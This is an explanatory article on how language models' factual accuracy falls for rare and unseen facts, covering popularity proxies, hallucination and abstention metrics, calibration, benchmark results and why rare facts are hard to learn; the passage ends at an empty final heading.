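# Rare and unseen facts in language models: how accuracy falls, and whether models can tell what they do not know

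## What does it mean for a language model to know a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People often put factual questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models. The answers tend to be good when the subject is famous and much worse when it is obscure. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that, on obscure subjects, models often produce a fluent falsehood instead of admitting ignorance. The model may lack the fact, or it may hold the fact but fail to retrieve it. Researchers can test which is the case, but they must first define what "knowing" means for a machine that predicts text.

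### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model learns facts during pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large body of text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the network's output, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. After training on the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", "Florence" becomes slightly more likely to follow "Dante was born in". With enough such adjustments, the model completes the sentence correctly and usually answers the matching question too. Nobody enters the fact directly, and the weights contain no row for Dante that an engineer could look up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text also has no labels marking statements as true or false, so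 pretraining provides only examples of fluent writing.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, or parameters, without documents or a search tool. A closed-book question is one that the model must answer this way. Text in the prompt doesn't change the weights, and the model processes it afresh each time. In retrieval, a system fetches documents from a store or the web and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, so the model can state a fact that its weights never held.

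An unseen fact is one that was not in the training text, such as the result of an election held after the training cutoff (the date where the collected text ends). A model can dependably get such a fact only from the prompt. A question about an invented subject, such as the mayor of a made-up town, has no true answer, and the only good response is to decline or to point out that the town does not exist.

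### The long tail and its stand-ins

The frequencies of facts in web text roughly follow a power law, in which a small share of facts appear very often and most appear rarely. These rare facts, which each appear only a few times in the training text, make up the long tail. Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of where the long tail begins.

Ideally, researchers would identify rare facts by counting how often each one appears in a model's training text. Most developers keep that text private, so researchers use the popularity of a fact's subject as a proxy. They usually measure popularity by views of the subject's Wikipedia page or by the number of documents in an open collection that mention the subject.

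Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to count the documents that name both the subject of a question and its answer, assuming that such documents probably connect the two. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it counts documents that name both Dante and Florence. They checked 300 question-and-answer pairs by hand, reading one counted document for each. Only 33% of those documents held enough to answer the question, and another 27% held something relevant. Counting only the subject is even cruder. On questions where the subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mention the subject no longer tracks accuracy. Across five text collections, the counts put questions in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a count from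 an open collection is a fair guess at the count in a closed one.

Page views measure how many people looked a subject up, which is a less direct measure of training exposure. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could compare the two directly because the developers of the OLMo models publish their entire training text, about 7.4 trillion tokens. From a random sample of people, places, organisations, artworks and products, they took the 200 rarest and the 200 most common of each type. Over all 2,000 subjects, page views and exposure had an average rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.41 among the common subjects and 0.10 among the rare ones.

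The design inflates the 0.76, because with the middle of the range removed, any measure that can tell the famous from the obscure will score well. It also lowers the other two figures, because order is harder to recover within a narrow band. Results from other comparisons vary widely. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between popularity and frequency for 525 concepts in The Pile, an open training collection, while *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds only about 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Page views seem good enough to separate well-known subjects from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure subjects is rarer, and the interesting failures occur among obscure subjects.

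### One fact, several verdicts

The usual way to test whether a language model knows a fact is to ask it and grade the answer. Some philosophical definitions of knowledge require more, such as a justification or a coherent set of related beliefs. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five definitions from epistemology and reports a survey in which philosophers and computer scientists favoured different ones. Looking inside the network doesn't resolve the question either, because companies keep the weights of many leading models closed, and researchers still dispute whether the methods for reading stored facts out of open models work reliably. That leaves the model's answers as evidence, but different ways of asking lead to different conclusions about whether it knows a fact.

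A model's answer can depend on how its tokens are chosen. In greedy decoding, the system picks the most probable token at every step. In sampling, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tried both methods on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples before it, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each set. When they asked what work Scott McGrew does, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor". The correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the sampled answers.

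Across the whole dataset, the model's greedy answer was right every time for 24% of questions and some of the time for 23%. For another 17%, only sampling ever produced the right answer, and for the remaining 36%, neither method did. The model therefore knows 24% of the facts if knowing requires a right greedy answer every time, 47% if it requires at least one right greedy answer, and 64% if at least one right answer from either method is enough.

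The wording of a question matters as much as randomness in decoding. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) fixed the decoding to remove randomness, then reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models and checked automatically that the meaning was unchanged. Average accuracy typically moved by five percentage points or less, but the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across rewordings for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting verdicts. Some of these changes were between wrong answers and refusals. On one set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1% in the original wording and 6.8% by majority, yet its verdict changed on 21.8%. Right answers gained or lost can account for at most 15.9 points of that, so at least 5.9 points must be changes between wrong answers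 and refusals.

Researchers therefore use separate names for the lenient and the strict standard. Encoding means that the fact is stored in the weights, and recall means that the model can produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test for both. They count a fact as encoded if the model produces it under at least one of two prompts that reproduce the fact's original passage up to the missing name. They count it as known only if the model passes all four of their ordinary questions, which vary the phrasing and also ask about the fact in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and where did Oasis play its first gig?). The model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers in eight tries are right. They turn off thinking (the intermediate reasoning a model generates before its final answer) for the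 encoding test, because reasoning might let a model work out a fact that it had never stored.

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the facts it can state reliably and those it cannot. Where that line falls depends on how questions are phrased. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, therefore defines a wider boundary, which includes any fact the model states in response to at least one phrasing, and a narrower one, closer to the usual sense of "reliably", which includes only facts it states in response to every phrasing.

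Even the lenient standard can miss knowledge, because a model may encode a right answer that it never produces. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. They also trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers using the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries.

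### Known, weak and unknown

For large-scale work researchers need a rule that they can apply cheaply to every fact. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, who mapped several hundred thousand Arabic and English facts, simplified the 2024 scheme. They draw eight answers to each question at a moderate temperature and sort by the share that is right:

| Label | Share of answers right | Out of eight |
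|---|---|---|
| Known | at least 75% | 6 to 8 |
| Weak | at least 25%, below 75% | 2 to 5 |
| Unknown | below 25% | 0 or 1 |

There is no separate greedy test. A fact that the model gets right only once in eight answers counts as unknown here but would have counted as weakly known in the PaLM study, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

Eight draws give a fairly reliable count of unknown facts, but they are too few to reliably label any one fact as weak. If each draw has a 75% chance of being right, six or more of the eight will be right in about 68% of runs, and the fact will drop to weak in nearly a third. A fact with a 1% chance per draw will be labeled unknown more than 99% of the time. When Aijaz and colleagues retested with fresh draws, 98.9% of unknown labels stayed the same, compared with 59.6% of weak ones.

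"Unknown" also doesn't distinguish a model that declined to answer eight times from one that named eight wrong towns, and those are very different outcomes for anyone relying on the answer.

### Right, wrong and declined

Abstention means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". A hallucination is a wrong answer stated as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

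The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of closed-book knowledge, uses this definition and includes partly correct answers in the denominator. OpenAI divides by all questions instead, which gives a lower rate for the same responses whenever the model gets anything right.

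An invented example illustrates these measures. Two models each get 40 of 100 questions right. Model A guesses at the other 60 and gets them all wrong, while Model B declines to answer 54 and gets 6 wrong. The net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, is −20 for Model A and 34 for Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 40 / 60 / 0 | 40 / 6 / 54 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
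| Hallucination rate | 60 ÷ 60 = 100% | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 60% | 6% |
| Net score | 40 − 60 = −20 | 40 − 6 = +34 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, with 40 correct answers each, but someone who believes every answer will come away with 60 falsehoods from Model A and six from Model B. If one of Model A's 60 wrong guesses had been right, its accuracy would be higher than Model B's, 41 to 40, despite a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of −18.

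The other measures also have weaknesses. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, so it beats Model A even though it helps no one. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own index. The net score also weighs the harm of a wrong answer equally with the benefit of a right one, which may be reasonable for a pub quiz but is much too lenient for questions about drug doses.

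### Two ways for confidence to be good

To decline the questions it would get wrong, a system needs a number that is usually higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. This number might be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or a percentage it writes when asked how sure it is. Researchers judge such numbers on two properties that are easy to confuse.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 40% of the answers it gives with 40% confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and it is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know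 but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration error and AUROC can differ widely in how they rate Model A's confidence. Suppose it gives all 100 answers 40% confidence. Exactly 40% are right, so the calibration error is zero. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence scores can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. Now suppose it gives each right answer 99% confidence and each wrong one 95%. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.57, which is very high. But AUROC is 1.0, and withholding every answer below 97% confidence would remove all 60 wrong answers and keep all 40 right ones.

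For abstention, then, discrimination is the first property to look for, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) recommends. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that a ranking is less useful in deployment, because adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged even though the confidences no longer match the model's accuracy. This objection matters when someone has to choose the cut-off. The 97% rule works only because we know which of Model A's answers were wrong. An operator without graded answers would have good reason to accept a false answer given with 95% confidence.

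## How far does accuracy fall on rare and unseen facts?

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues reported that BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of trivia questions right when about ten of its training documents named both the subject of the question and the answer. It got more than 55% right when about ten thousand documents did. This was one of the first measurements of accuracy on rare facts to use the text a large model had trained on.

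### Rare facts or hard questions?

The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of queries typed into Google. Each prompt contained four worked examples and then a closed-book question, and the model's answer had to match an accepted answer exactly. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in every model, from 125 million parameters to 176 billion. Even for common facts, with more than 100,000 relevant documents per question, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM, which has 560 million parameters.

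TriviaQA questions mostly concern facts that appear in between 100 and 100,000 documents, so a model's average score on the collection is a poor measure of its accuracy on rare facts. The curve has no point for unseen facts because Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a document count of zero. They suspected that their software had misidentified the names in those questions.

Confusing or badly written questions don't explain this correlation. When people could read the relevant Wikipedia page, they were most accurate on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents, perhaps because obscure subjects have short pages and attract simple questions. This doesn't show that people know the answers, since they had the page in front of them.

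As a stronger check, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Deleting the documents would have made little difference if those questions had been easy for some other reason.

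The experiment has two weaknesses. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. A third model, trained after deleting the same amount of unrelated text, would have shown how much of the accuracy loss came from the shorter training. Both models also did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so deleting those documents could hardly lower accuracy. The experiment therefore establishes that documents produce knowledge of common facts, but extending this conclusion to rare facts assumes that the curve continues in the same direction.

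Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to overcome rarity through size alone. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Extrapolating that line, they found that a model would need over 10<sup>18</sup> (one quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of people reading the page. Their introduction gives a size a thousand times smaller, one quadrillion parameters, as its example of what would be needed.

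Neither number is much use as a forecast. The BLOOM models differ in size by a factor of about 300, and reaching a quintillion parameters means extending the trend line by a further factor of more than five million. The estimate also assumes that only size changes. According to the paper, more text would help only modestly, because a fivefold increase usually brings small gains and facts that are rare in one collection of text tend to be rare in the others.

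### Head, torso and tail

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) ranked subjects by popularity rather than by document counts, using figures such as the number of votes for a film on IMDb. They divided each ranked list into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For films, the head has 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million.

Sun and colleagues tested 16 models on 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects, with equal numbers from the head, torso and tail. The prompt asked for a brief answer, or "unsure" if the model lacked confidence. ChatGPT graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample of 840. The table shows results for two of the models. Its last column divides by only the questions the model did not answer correctly, whereas Sun and colleagues divide by all questions.

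| Model | Subjects | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | Torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 41% |

Accuracy fell by about half for GPT-4 and by more than 60% for Llama 2 between popular and obscure subjects. GPT-4 declined to answer far more often as subjects became obscure, and it gave fewer wrong answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones. Llama 2 declined about equally often throughout, so wrong answers replaced nearly all the right answers it lost. Accuracy can therefore fall without wrong answers becoming more common, at least when the prompt lets the model decline to answer.

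Accuracy differs widely between fields, which the averages don't show. On films, GPT-4 scored 59.3% in the head, 55.0% in the torso and 10.9% in the tail. On academic research, it scored only 15.8% even in the head, probably because a leading journal or scholar is much less well known than a leading film. Each label describes a position on one field's list, so the same label covers very different amounts of training text in different fields.

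Even on the most popular tenth of head subjects, GPT-4's accuracy was only 46.0%. Part of the reason is that famous subjects have obscure facts too. Asked for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, GPT-4 named Balliol, another Oxford college, when the answer was Churchill College, Cambridge. Sun and colleagues also grouped the general questions by how common the attribute was, and the pattern was less consistent. GPT-4 did better on common attributes (42.9% against 36.8% for rare ones), while ChatGPT did slightly worse on them.

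### The other Abe Lincoln

Another of GPT-4's errors points to a general problem with long-tail tests. When asked who wrote the 1996 book *Choke*, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a well-known novel with the same title. The correct answer was Stuart Woods.

Obscure subjects often share a name with famous ones. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) uses the example of Abe Lincoln, the name of both a president and a much less famous musician. If a test question generated from the musician's database entry asks when Abe Lincoln was born, the grader will mark the president's birth date wrong, even though it is a sensible answer. Most people who use a shared name mean its most famous owner, so these marking errors mainly affect questions about rare subjects and exaggerate the drop in accuracy.

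In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found that 8–30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA, WITQA and EntityQA, three popular sets of factual questions, named a subject whose name was not unique. When they used links between Wikipedia subjects to make the questions specific and tested models again, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%. Retrieval systems gained significantly more than closed-book models, so the closed-book gain is probably well below 24.7%. The difference makes sense if a search for an ambiguous name tends to return the page of a more famous namesake.

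To see how much of the drop could remain without ambiguous questions, suppose a model scores 60% on popular subjects and 20% on rare ones, and 30% of the rare questions are ambiguous, the top of the range. Assume it misses all the ambiguous questions as written, but would do as well on them as on other rare questions if they were clear. Its score on clear rare questions is then 20 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 31. If only 8% of the rare questions are ambiguous, the gap shrinks to 38. Most of the gap would close only if the ambiguous questions were unusually easy once clarified.

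*Head-to-Tail* provides more direct evidence that the drop is real. Sun and colleagues added identifying details where names might clash, such as the year in the question about *Choke*, and GPT-4's accuracy still halved between head and tail. Even with the year, GPT-4 named the wrong author for *Choke*. Adding such details corrects the marking, but the model can still confuse the subject of a question with a famous namesake.

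### What models from 2026 can recall

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now old models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions on which reliable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The prompt told each model to give every value it recalled, or to say that it knew none.

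To find the questions, Pan and colleagues searched web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. They first sorted the pages by topic, which cut the number of pairs to compare by at least 93%, and then used a language model to pick out pairs that contradicted each other. They kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported both answers. People then checked the remaining questions.

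GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses of 32 models and agreed with human graders on 90–93% of the responses they checked. A response failed if it contained neither of the two accepted answers or added a value that contradicted them. Results for 12 of the models follow.

| Model | Both accounts | One account | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
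| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.8% | 56.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 64.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 53.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.9% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

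The best models gave at least one accepted answer, with no contradiction, about 97% of the time. This score probably overstates how well they know rare facts, because the questions are less obscure than the method suggests. Badly written pages can be about famous people, and this set includes questions about Marilyn Monroe and Frederick Douglass. Requiring authoritative sources also excludes facts that only one or two web pages mention. In addition, having two accepted answers gives a model two chances to be right.

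ElephantBench has no matching group of questions about common facts, so it can't measure how far accuracy drops for any of these models. Small models still fail often on it. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81.4% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion.

Giving only one account is not always a fault, either. Models that gave both dates for Mother Teresa typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th. A model that replies "26 August" answers the question correctly but gets only partial credit. The scores for both accounts are best read as a measure of how many reports a model has learned, including some that are mistaken or answer a slightly different question.

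Frequency seems to affect this as well. Pan and colleagues counted the documents in their collection that supported each account, leaving out those they had used to write the questions. They then estimated how the answers varied with each count while holding the other fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the count for the more common account went with 10.2 percentage points fewer failures and 14.2 points more answers that gave a single account. The same increase for the less common account went with 15.1 points more answers that gave both. These are correlations, and the collection is only a stand-in for the private text most of the models were trained on, but the results fit the pattern in Kandpal and colleagues' curve.

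Thinking before answering helped some large models recall both accounts. It added 14.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.9 for GPT-OSS-120B, but at most 4.4 for any Qwen3.5 model. The two smallest Qwen models lost 0.6 and 0.4 points, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that thinking can suppress the less familiar account in small models. In their example, Qwen3.5-2B gave both 1817 and 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year without thinking, but only 1818 with it. The losses amount to about seven and four questions out of 1,094, so they could easily be chance.

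Different models also recalled different things. Taking the best of the 32 models' responses to each question raised the share with both accounts to 81.2% and left no failures. A real system is unlikely to match this, because the method picks the best response after marking and gives full credit to lucky guesses. Still, for 206 questions, no model gave both accounts.

### Facts outside the training text

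Researchers can measure accuracy on unseen facts only if they can search the training text. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of about 97 million educational web pages. They searched the collection for the answers to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages.

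The search had three steps:

1. BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, found the 100 best matches for each question.
2. A program looked for the exact text of the answer in those documents.
3. A language model read the words around each match and judged whether they really answered the question.

The last step matters because an answer can appear in a document by coincidence. For one question about women's college basketball, the correct winner, South Carolina, appeared on a page about a different game. After all three steps, 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD items had a supporting document. Gu and colleagues label the rest unsupported.

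The 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model almost never answered the unsupported questions correctly:

| Closed-book, exact match | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Unsupported | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Those two small percentages come to about 10 questions out of 1,220 and 46 out of 3,076. A model could get these right by guessing. Naming a likely country or year will sometimes work, and a random guess between two possible answers has a 50% chance of being right. The model could also infer the answer from the question, for instance by assuming that a composer with a Polish surname is Polish. SQuAD questions can contain such clues, because the people who wrote them could see the answer.

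The remaining possibility is that the fact was in the training text after all. The search covered only 100 documents per question and required the exact wording, so a page with "Dec. 1972" would not count as support for "December 1972". The language model that checked the matches could have rejected a valid one. The search also covered only the pretraining text, so it would have missed any answers the model learned during fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training.

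There are only 56 right answers, so someone could read them all and make a fair guess at the cause of each. Gu and colleagues treat the low scores as evidence that their labels are accurate. The scores do put a limit on leaks, since all three causes together produced no more than 1.5%, but that limit applies only to facts this model could have recalled. The model also missed about 80% of the supported Natural Questions items, so many unsupported labels could be wrong without raising the score much.

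Some unsupported questions are also poor tests of knowledge. The basketball question is about who won "last year", so the right answer depends on when someone asked it. A larger model would probably score higher on unseen facts anyway, because it can make better guesses and inferences, so a higher score would not show that it had stored those facts. Correct answers about events after a training cutoff would not show this either.

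Among the supported questions, Gu and colleagues found the familiar pattern of accuracy rising with the number of supporting documents. For models of 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers with more than 50 supporting documents as for answers with one to five. Most of the questions had 20 or fewer supporting documents, so the pattern isn't confined to a few unusual questions.

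The smallest nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, showed no slope. Gu and colleagues suggest that they lack the capacity to memorise. But these models scored below 1% on exact match closed-book, and only 2–3% on Natural Questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that can't copy an answer from a passage lacks a more basic skill than recall, so its scores are weak evidence of what it has stored.

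### With the answer in the prompt

Models that can read a passage answer more accurately when given one. On supported Natural Questions items, a short extract from the training text raised the 1.9-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy from 19.6% to 46.8%, and that of the best 2.2-billion-parameter model from 25.0% to 50.3%. On SQuAD, the original Wikipedia passages worked better than extracts from FineWeb-Edu, and the best model reached 72.1%. Accuracy still rose with the answer's frequency in the training text, but much less steeply than without a passage, especially on SQuAD.

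Kandpal and colleagues had found an even bigger change with GPT-Neo, an older family of open models. When given the part of the Wikipedia page that held the answer, the models did best on the rarest facts, as people had. The researchers also tested a real search, using BM25 to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt instead of a hand-picked passage. Accuracy improved for facts at every document count, and most for rare ones. The search was somewhat worse at finding rare facts, so part of the original problem moved from the model to the search engine.

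Gu and colleagues also tested whether having seen a fact in training helps a model when it is given the passage. They gave the larger nanochat models the original SQuAD passages and compared accuracy on supported and unsupported questions. Accuracy was 10 to 13 percentage points higher on supported questions when measured by exact match, but only 4 to 6 points higher when a language model graded the answers for meaning.

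More than half of the advantage therefore disappears with a more forgiving grader. One likely reason is that long or unusually worded answers are less likely to turn up in a search for exact text, so their questions are counted as unsupported, and such answers are also harder to reproduce word for word. The remaining lead is consistent with Gu and colleagues' view that stored knowledge and a supplied passage complement each other. It could also mean that facts missing from 97 million educational pages are harder to understand.

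Real searches also return irrelevant documents. In another test on Natural Questions, with answers graded for meaning, a 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 22.6% with no document, 49.2% with only the answer passage, and 19.4% with only an irrelevant document. Adding one irrelevant document between the answer passage and the question lowered the 49.2% score to 44.7%, and adding four lowered it to 37.8%. Xion and colleagues reached a compatible result with purpose-built retrieval systems. Fetching more documents did not in itself improve accuracy on rare subjects, but supplying exactly the right information produced high accuracy.

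## Why are rare facts hard to learn?

Models do much better on rare facts when the prompt supplies the fact, so most of the difficulty seems to start in pretraining. Training on a fact once changes the weights only slightly, and training on later text gradually undoes the change. The weights also have limited capacity, which rare facts share with the rest of the training text. Even a model that remembered all of its training text would make some errors, because no training text contains every fact.

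### What one appearance does

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked how OLMo, an open model, learned individual facts. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo, added new passages to the training text, and measured the probability the model gave the right words after every training step. GPT-4 wrote the passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so OLMo could not have seen the facts before. The researchers added some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

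Each time a fact appeared, the probability of the right words jumped, then fell as the model trained on other text. Some of each gain remained when the fact next appeared, so the gains accumulated over ten appearances. The probability fell quickly at first and then more slowly, dropping about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

Word-for-word repeats produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about level. Chang and colleagues take this as a reason to remove duplicates from training text. The difference in fading was clear in the versions trained on 170 billion and 500 billion tokens. It had mostly disappeared in the version trained on 1.5 trillion, and had reversed there for facts the model had to piece together from several sentences.

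If a gain keeps fading at the same pace, it eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues therefore hypothesize a "learnability threshold". If a fact's appearances are further apart than this, each gain disappears before the next appearance, and no amount of training will teach the fact. The hypothesis would explain why rare facts can stay unlearned in a very long training run, but it depends on extending a fitted line well past closely spaced appearances. The initial gain from each appearance was also no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion, although it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one.

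Badhe and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of the training procedure. A fact's expected effect on the weights is proportional to how often it appears, so common text causes most of the changes and can overwrite the effect of a rare fact. Networks also store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that this overlap harms rare features most.

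### One wording is not enough

A fact that appears on a single web page also comes in a single wording, and a model can memorize that wording without being able to answer questions about the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, trained models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography and the sentences were always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies but answered almost none of the questions. Larger models and longer training didn't help. Accuracy improved greatly when each person had several biographies with varied wording and shuffled sentences.

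Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity to find out why. In a fixed biography, the employer always follows the same birthday, town and university, so a model can predict it from all those words together, but a question supplies only the name. In the models trained on varied text, the facts were almost entirely recoverable from the activity at the person's name, so a question can retrieve them.

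Models probably do better than this on real rare facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, whom they called celebrities, accuracy also rose for the people who had just one biography. The web has plenty of varied text about famous people, so training on it gives a model practice in linking facts to names.

### Counting facts in bits

Researchers count knowledge in bits to measure how much fits in a model's weights. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among *n* equally likely options takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) again used invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, because they knew exactly how many options each attribute had.

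| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

Facts that follow from other facts need no extra storage. For example, the biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city.

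A model that gives the right employer with certainty holds all eight bits, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the 263 employers holds none. Allen-Zhu and Li added up these bits for all the people, included the bits for their names, and divided the total by the number of parameters. They tested models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models held about 1 bit per parameter.

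At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. That is enough for about 290 million of these biographies, not counting the names, or half as many if each fact appears only 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li believe 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate at 20.5 billion words. Their estimate assumes that the text holds less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they didn't measure. It also applies the 2-bit ratio to a model 14 times larger than any they trained for this test.

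Other experiments give different ratios. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for small models trained on random labels. At these ratios, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25 billion or 5.5 billion bits. The tasks differ, and a random string is not a fact that someone can ask about, so the figure of 2 bits is best treated as a rough guide.

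### Why spare room doesn't help

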